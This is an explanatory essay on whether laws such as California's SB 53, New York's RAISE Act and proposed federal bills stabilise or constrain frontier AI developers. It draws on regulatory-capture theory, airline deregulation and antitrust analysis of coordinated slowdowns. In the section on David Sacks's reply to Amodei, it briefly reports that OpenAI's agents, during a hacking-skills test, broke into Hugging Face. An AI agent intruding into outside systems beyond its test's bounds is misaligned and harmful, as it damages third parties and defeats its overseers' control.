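# Does state regulation of AI developers stabilise the industry or constrain it?

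## What it means for regulation to stabilise or constrain AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California enacted a law aimed at them in September 2025, New York followed that December, and by late 2026 several bills were pending in Congress. Some people think such laws make the industry more secure by keeping rivals out, calming the public or preventing harsher measures, while others think the laws impose limits that the companies would not otherwise accept.

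The dispute sharpened on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a federal law to slow the development of the strongest models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo the same day asking for shared limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, found this odd because most businesses have fought limits on competition and these two were pleading for them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attributed the requests to "regulatory capture", meaning a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Amodei had faced that charge before and mentioned it in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

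Other critics thought the plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that AI safety experts believed it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar called for an outright ban on AI too powerful to control. Critics thus said both that the proposal would burden everyone except the largest companies and that it would let those companies carry on. Both complaints could be partly right, because they concern different effects on different companies.

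### Regulating a company, a model or a use

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare three possible targets for AI law. Use-based regulation targets what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants. The burden falls first on the business using the AI, such as an employer or a bank, and reaches the developer later, when compliance costs deter customers.

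Model-based regulation applies to models based on a property they have, usually the amount of computation used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but never became law. Computation gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers companies that are far from the frontier. The bill's drafters tried to fix this by adding a second test, a training cost of at least $100 million. A training threshold also doesn't account for how much of a system's ability comes from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it.

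Company-based regulation applies to the developer itself, for instance to any firm that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this approach entity-based regulation and prefer it. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way. Such a rule can cover conduct not tied to any single model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

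The choice of trigger matters here because it determines who bears the cost of compliance. Real statutes mix the triggers. Under California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers face the law's fines, and only they must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes an amendment that moved New York towards the company-based model by replacing a computation test for large developers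 with California's revenue test.

### The main instruments in December 2026

California's governor presented SB 53 as the nation's first frontier AI safety law, as Morrison Foerster (2025) noted at the signing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU and Chinese rules are older. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report incidents. Under China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before releasing a public service that could sway opinion.

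On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement at the federal level in the United States. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) adds that nobody has specified who picks the auditors or what standards they apply.

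Three bills show the range of proposals in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which two representatives from opposite parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), combines audits with emergency powers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains it clause by clause. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises the strictest bill. A notice from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gives the bill's penalties, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to September.

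| Instrument | Legal status | Coverage | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect January 2027 | Frontier developers active in New York; main duties above $500 million revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Morrison Foerster |
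| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties, as a rule, above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Generative AI services open to the public in mainland China | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | Text of the Measures |
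| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six signatory companies | None | NDTV Profit |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | $10 million per violation per day; criminal if wilful | Rep. Lori Trahan's office |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earn $500 million a year | $20 million a day | Broadband Breakfast |
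| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Any person or entity | "Corporate death penalty"; 20 years in prison | Sen. Bernie Sanders's office |

The penalties differ by orders of magnitude. In California, one fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of €1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied a 45-day emergency order could owe $450 million for a single violation. A small fine can still change conduct, because a public breach of the law may worry customers and investors more than the fine itself does. But the maximum fine at least limits how much a company could gain by paying it and continuing to break the law.

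None of the bills is close to certain to become law, and neither is a separate Senate draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes that draft as combining a duty of care with an override of state AI laws. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final text, or on preemption, where a federal law removes the states' power to make their own rules on the same matter.

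### What "industry" can mean

Much of the argument about whether a rule helps or hurts "the industry" fails to distinguish between its effects on the sector as a whole, on the position of incumbents (companies already established in the market when the rule is introduced) relative to newcomers, and on a single product line. A rule can help one of these and hurt another.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models, and incumbents collect $70 billion of it. A costly testing rule then drives out some newcomers and deters some buyers, and total sales fall by a fifth to $80 billion. Incumbents now collect 90% of that, or $72 billion, though the cost of testing may cancel out the $2 billion gain. From the same accurate figures, one analyst could report that the rule damaged the industry and another that it protected the industry.

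The rule in that example works as an entry barrier because it imposes a cost on new companies, which protects established ones. Sacks worries about this, and the usual response is to set thresholds that exempt smaller companies. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposed law would also apply only to frontier companies. How well thresholds address the worry depends on whether they stay at the same level. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could raise them by regulation, which would release companies from the law, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. California's legislature left open the possibility of regulating smaller developers later, finding that they may one day pose catastrophic risks and need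 further legislation.

A rule can also restrict one part of a company's business without restricting the rest. Amodei wants a waiting period before a developer may use a much more capable new model to build the next one, but the developer could keep selling chatbots during that time. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development across the sector until a new federal regulator is ready.

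### Rules that do both

A rule stabilises an industry when it makes profits, investment or permission to operate more secure than they would be without it. It constrains a developer when it makes the developer do something it otherwise wouldn't, or stops it from doing something it otherwise would. Security and freedom of action are separate, so a rule can stabilise the industry, constrain developers, do both or do neither.

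| | Constrains developers | Does not constrain developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Stabilises** | The FRONTIER Act as introduced: federal officials could suspend a model, and states could add no new duties on the same subjects | The clause in SB 53 that stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk |
| **Does not stabilise** | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: no superintelligence, and a pause of unknown length for advanced development | The order of September 2026 that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" |

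The FRONTIER Act is an example of the top left cell, which people tend to overlook. It would give the Secretary of Commerce the severe power to halt the development, release or internal use of a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. But a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, and at a hearing the Secretary has to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. An investor would therefore know who can stop a model, for how long and on what evidence, and would not have to worry about fifty state legislatures as well.

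Changing one clause can move a bill to a different place on the grid. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is reworking the act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. That would keep the act's limits on developers but remove much of the security it gives them. The superintelligence ban's place on the grid is also debatable, because banning the most frightening product might make the public more willing to accept the others.

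### The test of a binding rule

A rule binds a company, in the sense used here, if repealing it would change what the company does. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but the legislature recorded that the major developers already did so voluntarily. Although the requirement is law, it does not bind a company that would keep publishing without it.

Other parts of the statute may bind the same company. It must follow its own framework or face a fine, publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The first two duties would hardly affect a developer until it wanted to loosen its framework. A duty that one company already meets may also be new to another, since the legislature also found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently.

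A comparison with what would happen without a law has to specify whose obligations disappear. Suppose two developers could each wait 60 days before using a new model to develop its successor. Each values the outcome at 3 if both wait and at 1 if neither does. If only one waits, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Without a law, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both rush and get 1. A law that makes both wait gives each of them 3. The law binds both companies, because they would stop waiting if the legislature repealed it, but both would still vote for it.

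Whether real developers face payoffs like these is an empirical question, but Amodei argues along these lines when he claims that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies. If he is right, a company can sincerely want a rule that restrains it. A useful test is whether the company would want the rule repealed for all developers at once, because wanting an exemption for itself alone would show only that it likes an advantage.

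### What an observer could look for

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a law, so they have to infer its effects from indirect evidence. Signs of constraint would include delayed or cancelled models, products withheld from one jurisdiction, and money or staff moved into testing. Signs of stabilisation would include fewer new entrants, more exits among small firms, cheaper capital, steadier investment, and a public more willing to trust the companies and let them build.

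Each sign has to be compared with what developers would have done without the law. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, though no law required it to. If the delay had come a month after a statute took effect, many people would have credited the statute. The company's waiting period allows a better estimate of a law's effect. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. The law would therefore add 46 to 76 days to Anthropic's current wait, which is a rough measure of how much it would constrain the company. Even this estimate is uncertain, because a company may adopt a practice in anticipation of a law.

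Researchers could also compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it. But with five to ten American firms at the frontier, there will be very few on either side, and a single unusual company could produce the whole result.

Although easier to collect, market and opinion data are harder to interpret. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the waiting period. Investors may have expected a law that protects the company, but they may equally have liked the caution, or bought back in after the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans think AI has been developing too fast, a baseline for public trust before any federal statute. A later fall in that percentage would fit the view that regulation stabilises the industry,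 but opinion also responds to accidents, jobs and electricity bills.

A company's support for a rule is weaker evidence than any of these. When SB 53 was before the legislature, a California State Assembly analysis listed Anthropic among the supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless its author amended it. These positions suggest opposite conclusions about the law's effect. A developer may back a rule because it already complies, because the rule will cost its rivals more, because it wants everyone to wait together, because it hopes to avoid a stricter law, or because it believes the rule is right. Its letter to the committee would read much the same in every case. Opposition is just as ambiguous, since a company may fight a rule that would cost it little because it fears the next one.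 The clauses a company tries to remove are somewhat better evidence, because it has less reason to spend money on removing a clause that would change nothing.

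## The view that regulation protects large AI companies from competition

When Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture, he was applying a theory that two University of Chicago economists developed in the 1970s to explain why American regulators so often seemed to protect the industries they supervised. Airlines were one of their clearest examples. They also explained why such protection has limits, which affects how well the theory fits AI.

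### What an industry can gain from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He treated burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions. The state, unlike a company, has the power to compel people, and Stigler reasoned that an industry able to steer this power might use it to obtain cash subsidies, keep out new companies, fix prices or suppress substitutes for its product, as butter producers would like the state to do with margarine.

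Established companies have reason to prefer limits on entry to cash subsidies, because new companies can enter a subsidised industry and claim a share of the money. Stigler used this to explain the quotas on oil imports that protected American refiners. The quotas cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A subsidy of $2.5 billion would in theory have been worth as much to the industry, but the existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

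Voters put up with this because the quotas cost each of them little, about $25 a head when spread over some 200 million Americans. To do anything about it, a voter would have to learn how the quotas worked, find out which candidates opposed them, and care about that more than about any other issue in the election. An oil company with millions of dollars at stake has good reason to do that work and to help pay for campaigns. A representative who turns down ten industries therefore makes ten organised opponents and wins few votes in return.

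The theory predicts that small groups with large stakes will beat large groups with small stakes, unless the people who would lose are also few and organised. Stigler's own tests gave this prediction only modest support. He tried to use the size of each occupation and its concentration in cities to explain when American states began to license eleven occupations. For ten of the eleven, these factors explained less than a fifth of the variation in timing. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, notes that he ran only the most basic regressions and admitted that his data were crude.

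### Why the protection is partial

In Stigler's account, the regulator favours one group at the expense of everyone else. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, showed that a regulator who wants political support would rarely favour one group so completely. He wrote political support for the regulator as a function M(p, π), where p is the price of the product and π is the industry's profit. Support falls when the price rises, because customers object, and grows when profit rises, because producers reward the regulator.

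Profit itself depends on the price. It climbs from the competitive price to a peak at the monopoly price, then falls as customers give up buying. The regulator does best by raising the price until one more dollar would lose as much support among customers as it gains among producers:

M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

Here M_π is the support that an extra dollar of profit brings, and M_p is the change in support when the price goes up by a dollar. Since M_p is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so dπ/dp is positive too. A slightly higher price would therefore increase profit, so the regulator's chosen price is below the monopoly price.

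In an invented example, a product costs $20 a unit to make, and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Competition would push the price down to $20, leaving no profit, while a monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. If a regulator sets the price and gains one point of support for each dollar of profit but loses 40 points for each dollar added to the price, support is highest at $40, where the industry earns $1,200. If customers were angrier and the regulator lost 60 points for each dollar added, support would be highest at $30, where the industry would earn $700.

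A regulator would protect producers completely only if customers did not react to higher prices at all. Peltzman concluded from this that a government-run cartel earns its members less than a perfectly organised private one would. He also expected regulators to gain less from regulating an industry with a few competing companies, where the price is already between the monopoly and competitive levels, than from regulating a monopoly or a crowded market. Frontier AI, with five to ten American firms, looks more like the industry with a few competitors. The comparison is loose, though, because Peltzman modelled control of prices and entry, while most current AI bills concern safety.

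### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

Politicians rarely defend a law by saying it will raise an industry's profits. In 1983, Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* offered an explanation of how such laws pass anyway. Yandle had joined a federal council in 1976 to review costly regulations and expected businesses to welcome this, but some industry representatives feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of the rules.

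He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public. The two groups never need to meet, and the Baptists can be sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere and that some developers may share their concerns.

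Bootleggers pay nothing for a Sunday closing law, whereas AI developers would have to comply with the rules they support. They could still come out ahead if the rules cost their competitors more, a strategy that economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $3 to that of its smaller rivals. If the smaller companies need to charge $3 more to stay in business, and the market price rises by that much, the large company earns an extra $2 on every unit. Fixed costs almost automatically burden smaller companies more. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion and 20% from one with sales of $50 million.

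The strategy fails, and only raises the large company's own costs, if the law exempts smaller companies or if the smaller companies' costs do not affect the market price.

Stigler's paper gives an early example of the strategy. Long-distance trucks began to take business from the railroads in the 1920s, and the railroads fought back partly through state regulation. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

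### Airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. In 1976 Michael Levine, a former attorney at the board, wrote in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* that the airlines had lobbied for a regulator for a couple of years and that a lawyer for their trade association had drafted the legislation.

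The board let existing airlines keep their routes and made it very hard for new ones to enter. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, 79 airlines applied after 1950 for the certificate needed to fly major interstate routes, and the board never granted one to a new domestic airline. One applicant, World Airways, offered in 1966 to fly passengers across the country for $79. The board gave the application a low priority, then dismissed it under a rule that any application it had not heard within three years was moot. World Airways tried again later at $89, when the regulated fare was $174. Levine and an economist had calculated that the original plan would have returned 30 to 40% on the airline's investment, even with a quarter to a third of the seats empty.

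The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had no power over flights that stayed within one state, so researchers could compare fares with and without its control. In January 1976, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $22.50 at the Californian fare and $44 at the board's fare. From Dallas to San Antonio, the board's fare was $37, while Southwest Airlines, which then flew only within Texas, charged $25 during the working day and $15 at night and on weekends. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that the board's fares were as much as 50 to 100% higher than airlines would have charged without it.

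These comparisons could mislead, because the Californian airlines flew simple services on a few busy routes. But *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2007) describes a study by the economist Theodore Keeler that reached a similar result by estimating what flights cost to run. Keeler found that in 1968 regulated fares were between 20% and nearly 100% above long-run competitive costs. The same method predicted fares on the unregulated routes to within about 3%. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later judged his assumptions and methods generally valid.

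High fares did not make the airlines especially profitable, however. The board could stop them from competing on price but could not limit the number of flights, so they competed for passengers by adding flights, which left more seats empty. By Jordan's figures, the big interstate airlines filled 59% of their coach seats between 1954 and 1965, compared with 71% for the Californian airlines. When the board raised fares to restore profits, the airlines added still more flights and their costs rose again. Part of the gain also went to employees. Borenstein and Rose report estimates that regulation raised airline wages by a modest 10 to 15%.

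Under regulation, the airlines kept out new competitors for forty years and charged customers much more, yet earned roughly normal returns because they spent the extra money competing with one another by flying half-empty planes. Anyone who expects AI regulation to enrich the largest developers has to explain why they wouldn't also spend the extra money on competing, for example by buying computing power and hiring researchers.

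### Why Congress ended the airlines' protection

Levine thought in 1976 that airline deregulation was unlikely, because the airlines, the aircraft makers, the regulators and Congress all had reasons to keep regulation in place. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act two years later, which Stigler's theory had not led anyone to expect. Within a few years, Congress also deregulated much of trucking, natural gas and telecommunications.

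Several things had changed by then. Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee had investigated the board for eighteen months and heard 72 witnesses over ten days (Kennedy, 1976, *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*). Stigler's argument depends on information being hard for voters to get, and this kind of publicity makes it easier to get. A voter who reads that the same trip costs half as much inside California needs no further research. The board then changed sides. It approved discount fares in 1976, and in 1977 Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written a leading book on regulation and favoured reform, became its chairman.

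Yandle puts more weight on changes in what the industry wanted. Fuel had become expensive, people had moved, and new aircraft suited different routes, so the old arrangement was worth less to the airlines it protected. The industry's opposition to deregulation split and then gave way. Interstate truckers lost their protection too, although Rose estimated that regulation gave some of them extra earnings of around 15% of revenue. That is a problem for the explanation that the airlines gave way because they had competed away their profits and had little left to defend.

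Peltzman's model does not fully explain the reform either, because it implies that regulators favour producers when times are bad, and this reform came after an oil shock and weak growth. Borenstein and Rose conclude that none of the usual explanations fully accounts for why deregulation happened or why it came in 1978.

They are also cautious about how much passengers gained. Fares in 2005 were about 30% below the level that the board's old formula would have produced, which suggests a saving of some $28 billion that year. But the formula was based on airlines filling only 55% of their seats, and by 2005 they filled 77%. Allowing for fuller planes would shrink the saving to roughly $8 billion. Changing one assumption therefore changes the estimated cost of protection more than threefold, even for the textbook case of a protected industry, with decades of detailed data.

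### The charge against AI companies

Amodei has asked for regulation since at least 2023, when he recommended a system of testing and auditing to a Senate committee. Sacks replied to Amodei's September 2026 essay the next day, telling him and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down (reproduced in Townhall, 2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could set the pace themselves and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

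He thought they also had good commercial reasons to slow down. They could face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. He mentioned that in July OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If the companies insisted on their preferred law before slowing down, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

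Sacks returned to the subject after Amodei's second essay, writing that the safeguards in its plan "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He thought the safeguards would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were building for their own use. This argument applies the audit example above to AI, and it depends on whether the law would cover those small models.

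Sacks also complains that METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, is not independent enough to supply the evaluators Amodei wants working permanently inside the leading labs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* links METR to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that provides part of METR's funding. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

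Neither article gives an example of METR favouring Anthropic, and a shared funder is a weaker tie than a shared owner. The tie would matter more if a law required Anthropic's rivals to give the same evaluators access. A biased evaluator could be too lenient with one company or too harsh with its competitors, and outsiders would struggle to detect either.

The American Conservative suspects that the real target may be open models, which anyone can download and run. These are often cheap, and many of the best come from China. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, the safeguards on Anthropic's models hindered the work, so it used an open model called GLM. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly that laws written for a single technology entrench incumbents. He prefers general law, such as the rules on negligence and fraud. Sacks similarly objects to an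 approval process that would replace product liability.

The critics disagree about how competitive the market is. Sacks says Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly and are pulling further ahead. If so, they have few rivals at the frontier to keep out, and a law that covered only the frontier would mostly protect them from later challengers. R Street describes a much more open market, in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Large developers would gain more from protection in that market because they would face more competition.

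AI law also gives officials much less control over the market than the aviation board had. A new airline needed the board's permission to start flying, and the board could refuse because other airlines already served the route. California's SB 53 requires no such permission and sets no prices, so it could protect large companies only indirectly, through the cost of compliance. Amodei's proposal would go further by letting the government block the training or release of a model. How much that would protect large companies depends on the grounds for blocking a model.

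### Whether an agreed slowdown would be a cartel

The American Conservative argues that a coordinated slowdown would amount to a cartel, which is an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell or to keep prices up. AI companies lose money partly because each has to keep spending on larger models or risk falling behind. If they all slowed down together, they could cut that spending without worrying that a competitor would overtake them.

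The two developers in the earlier waiting-period example face the same incentives as two companies trying to fix prices, since each gains if both show restraint but is tempted to cheat. Nobody can tell a safety agreement from a cartel from the companies' payoffs alone, because the two differ in how they affect everyone else. Price-fixing makes customers worse off. A slowdown would also make them worse off, by delaying better models, but it might reduce the risk of a disaster that would hurt many people who had never bought anything from the companies.

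American courts may not be willing to make that comparison. Nicholas Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that they judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to restrict output, and a joint promise to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like one. Even if a court agreed to weigh benefits and harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public.

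The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, compares versions of a scheme in which a developer pauses work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact but still has some of the same effects. A formal pact carries the most risk. The features that would make it work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove in court that an illegal agreement existed. A company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

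Sacks was right that Anthropic and OpenAI could each slow down alone without changing antitrust law. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and such an agreement would create the legal problem. Amodei has asked for a limited antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, which is narrower than permission to pause together. Felstead prefers a statute that orders every frontier developer to stop when its models reach specified danger levels, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. He opposes any general exemption for AI labs and shares some of the critics' concern about the industry's concentration.

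### Replies to the protection argument

Amodei's main answer to Sacks is that only a law can bind every company, including, as the September essay put it, "those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Some evidence supports him. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter but, as Felstead notes, no lab paused.

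Critics can accept all of this and still object that the law would benefit Anthropic commercially. If the company would lose ground by slowing down alone, a law that also slows its rivals protects it from that loss. Amodei's answer explains why a slowdown might need a law, but it does not show that the law should require these particular audits or rely on these particular evaluators. Those choices would determine what smaller companies had to pay.

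Size thresholds would address much of Sacks's point about fixed costs while a company stayed small. The American Conservative still sees cause for concern. It cites a plan for industry cartels that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression, which applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. AI safety advocates could also press for lower thresholds. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter so that few safeguards remain.

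Finally, a company's motive for supporting a rule does not determine what the rule does. R Street says that rules from a mixed coalition burden smaller firms even when some of the companies involved share the advocates' concerns. By the same reasoning, a rule can still be useful when companies support it for selfish reasons. In Stigler's data on trucking in the early 1930s, states set stricter weight limits where trucks competed more directly with railroads, as his theory predicts. But they also set stricter limits where a smaller share of roads had high-quality surfaces, and heavy trucks do more damage to poor roads.

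## The view that regulation protects the industry from public anger and instability

A law can protect AI companies even if it doesn't keep out competitors. Suppose someone uses one company's model to shut down a hospital network. Customers might cancel contracts with every AI company, courts might award larger damages, and legislators might try to ban the technology. Those reactions might be milder if people already believed that a competent regulator was supervising AI companies, which would benefit start-ups as well as OpenAI.

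On this view, regulation benefits the whole sector by protecting it from threats posed by the public, the courts or the industry's own disorder, whereas in the competition argument large companies gain at the expense of small ones. This also explains why companies might prefer a law to voluntary promises. One company's promises can't protect the sector's reputation if the next accident happens at a competitor that made none.

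Historians and sociologists developed most of this theory to criticise laws that calm the public without helping it. AI companies make a similar claim in support of regulation when they argue that good rules build the trust their technology needs.

### Political capitalism

In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the left-wing American historian Gabriel Kolko argued that leading businessmen had wanted many of the federal reforms of 1900 to 1916 and shaped them to suit themselves. Earlier historians had mostly described the reforms as victories of the people over big business. Kolko used the term "political capitalism" for businesses' use of politics to get the stability, predictability and security that they cannot get in the market.

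By stability he meant relief from ruinous competition and violent swings in the economy. Predictability meant that managers could plan ahead because they knew what the rules would be. Security meant protection from the political attacks always possible in a democracy. Stability in this sense overlaps with the cartel argument, but security does not, since even a monopolist would want it.

Kolko thought businesses turned to the state out of weakness. Many companies had merged around 1900 to control their markets, but new competitors kept appearing. He also thought business leaders preferred federal regulation because popular movements were gaining strength in the states. An AI company that would rather deal with Congress than with fifty state legislatures has a similar preference, though its reason may simply be that one set of rules is cheaper to follow.

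Free-market economists such as Murray Rothbard admired Kolko's history and used it to argue against regulation. Kolko, who opposed capitalism, tried to distance himself from them. People who accept his account of who wanted the laws can therefore still disagree about whether the remedy is less regulation or regulation that business does not control.

### Symbolic reassurance

Kolko's account explains why businesses might want a law but not why the public would be satisfied with it. The political scientist Murray Edelman addressed that question in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). Congress had passed antitrust and other business laws with great publicity, and agencies often enforced them weakly. Edelman was puzzled that the people who had demanded these laws rarely protested.

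In his explanation, a large, unorganised group feels threatened by something it cannot easily understand or control. Legislators respond by naming the threat in a law and promising protection. Most people have no practical way to check what the agency does afterwards, so they take the law itself as evidence that someone has dealt with the problem, and they stop pressing. The companies stay organised, keep sending lawyers to the agency, and win the decisions that involve money. Nobody has to plan this, and the sponsors may sincerely believe in the law.

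Stigler argued that oil quotas survived because each voter lost too little to notice. Murray Edelman's theory is instead about voters who have noticed and are angry, until a law calms them down. Edelman's theory therefore predicts that political pressure will fall after a law passes, even if companies don't change what they do.

### A state that needs both profits and consent

In the 1970s, several writers influenced by Marx asked why governments would produce such laws. The American economist James O'Connor argued in *The Fiscal Crisis of the State* (1973) that a government has to help businesses make profits and also keep the public's acceptance, and that these two jobs often conflict. He called the second job legitimation, which means getting people to accept an activity or a power as rightful. Spending on roads and research mainly supports profits, while welfare payments mainly support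 acceptance. Taxpayers fund both and companies keep the profits, so O'Connor expected government spending to grow faster than revenue.

The German sociologist Claus Offe explained why officials would look after business even if nobody bribed them. A government does not run most companies, but it depends on taxes from what they produce. If investment falls, officials lose the money for everything else they want to do. Because they also need votes, they look for policies that keep investment going and that they can defend in public as good for everyone.

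In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a reason why such policies might fail. People may regard a market loss as bad luck, but once the government manages the economy, they expect it to explain the loss. Each intervention gives officials more to justify, and Habermas thought they could not simply manufacture the shared beliefs that would make people accept their explanations.

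On Offe's reasoning, a government that depends on AI investment should look for rules that reassure voters without stopping that investment. Habermas's argument suggests that such rules could backfire. If a federal official approved a model under such a rule and the model later caused a disaster, voters might blame the government as well as the company.

### When companies define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman wrote about company procedures that satisfy judges, whereas Murray Edelman wrote about laws that calm the public. Her book *Working Law* (2016) examines American civil rights law, which bans discrimination at work but leaves unclear what an employer must do to comply.

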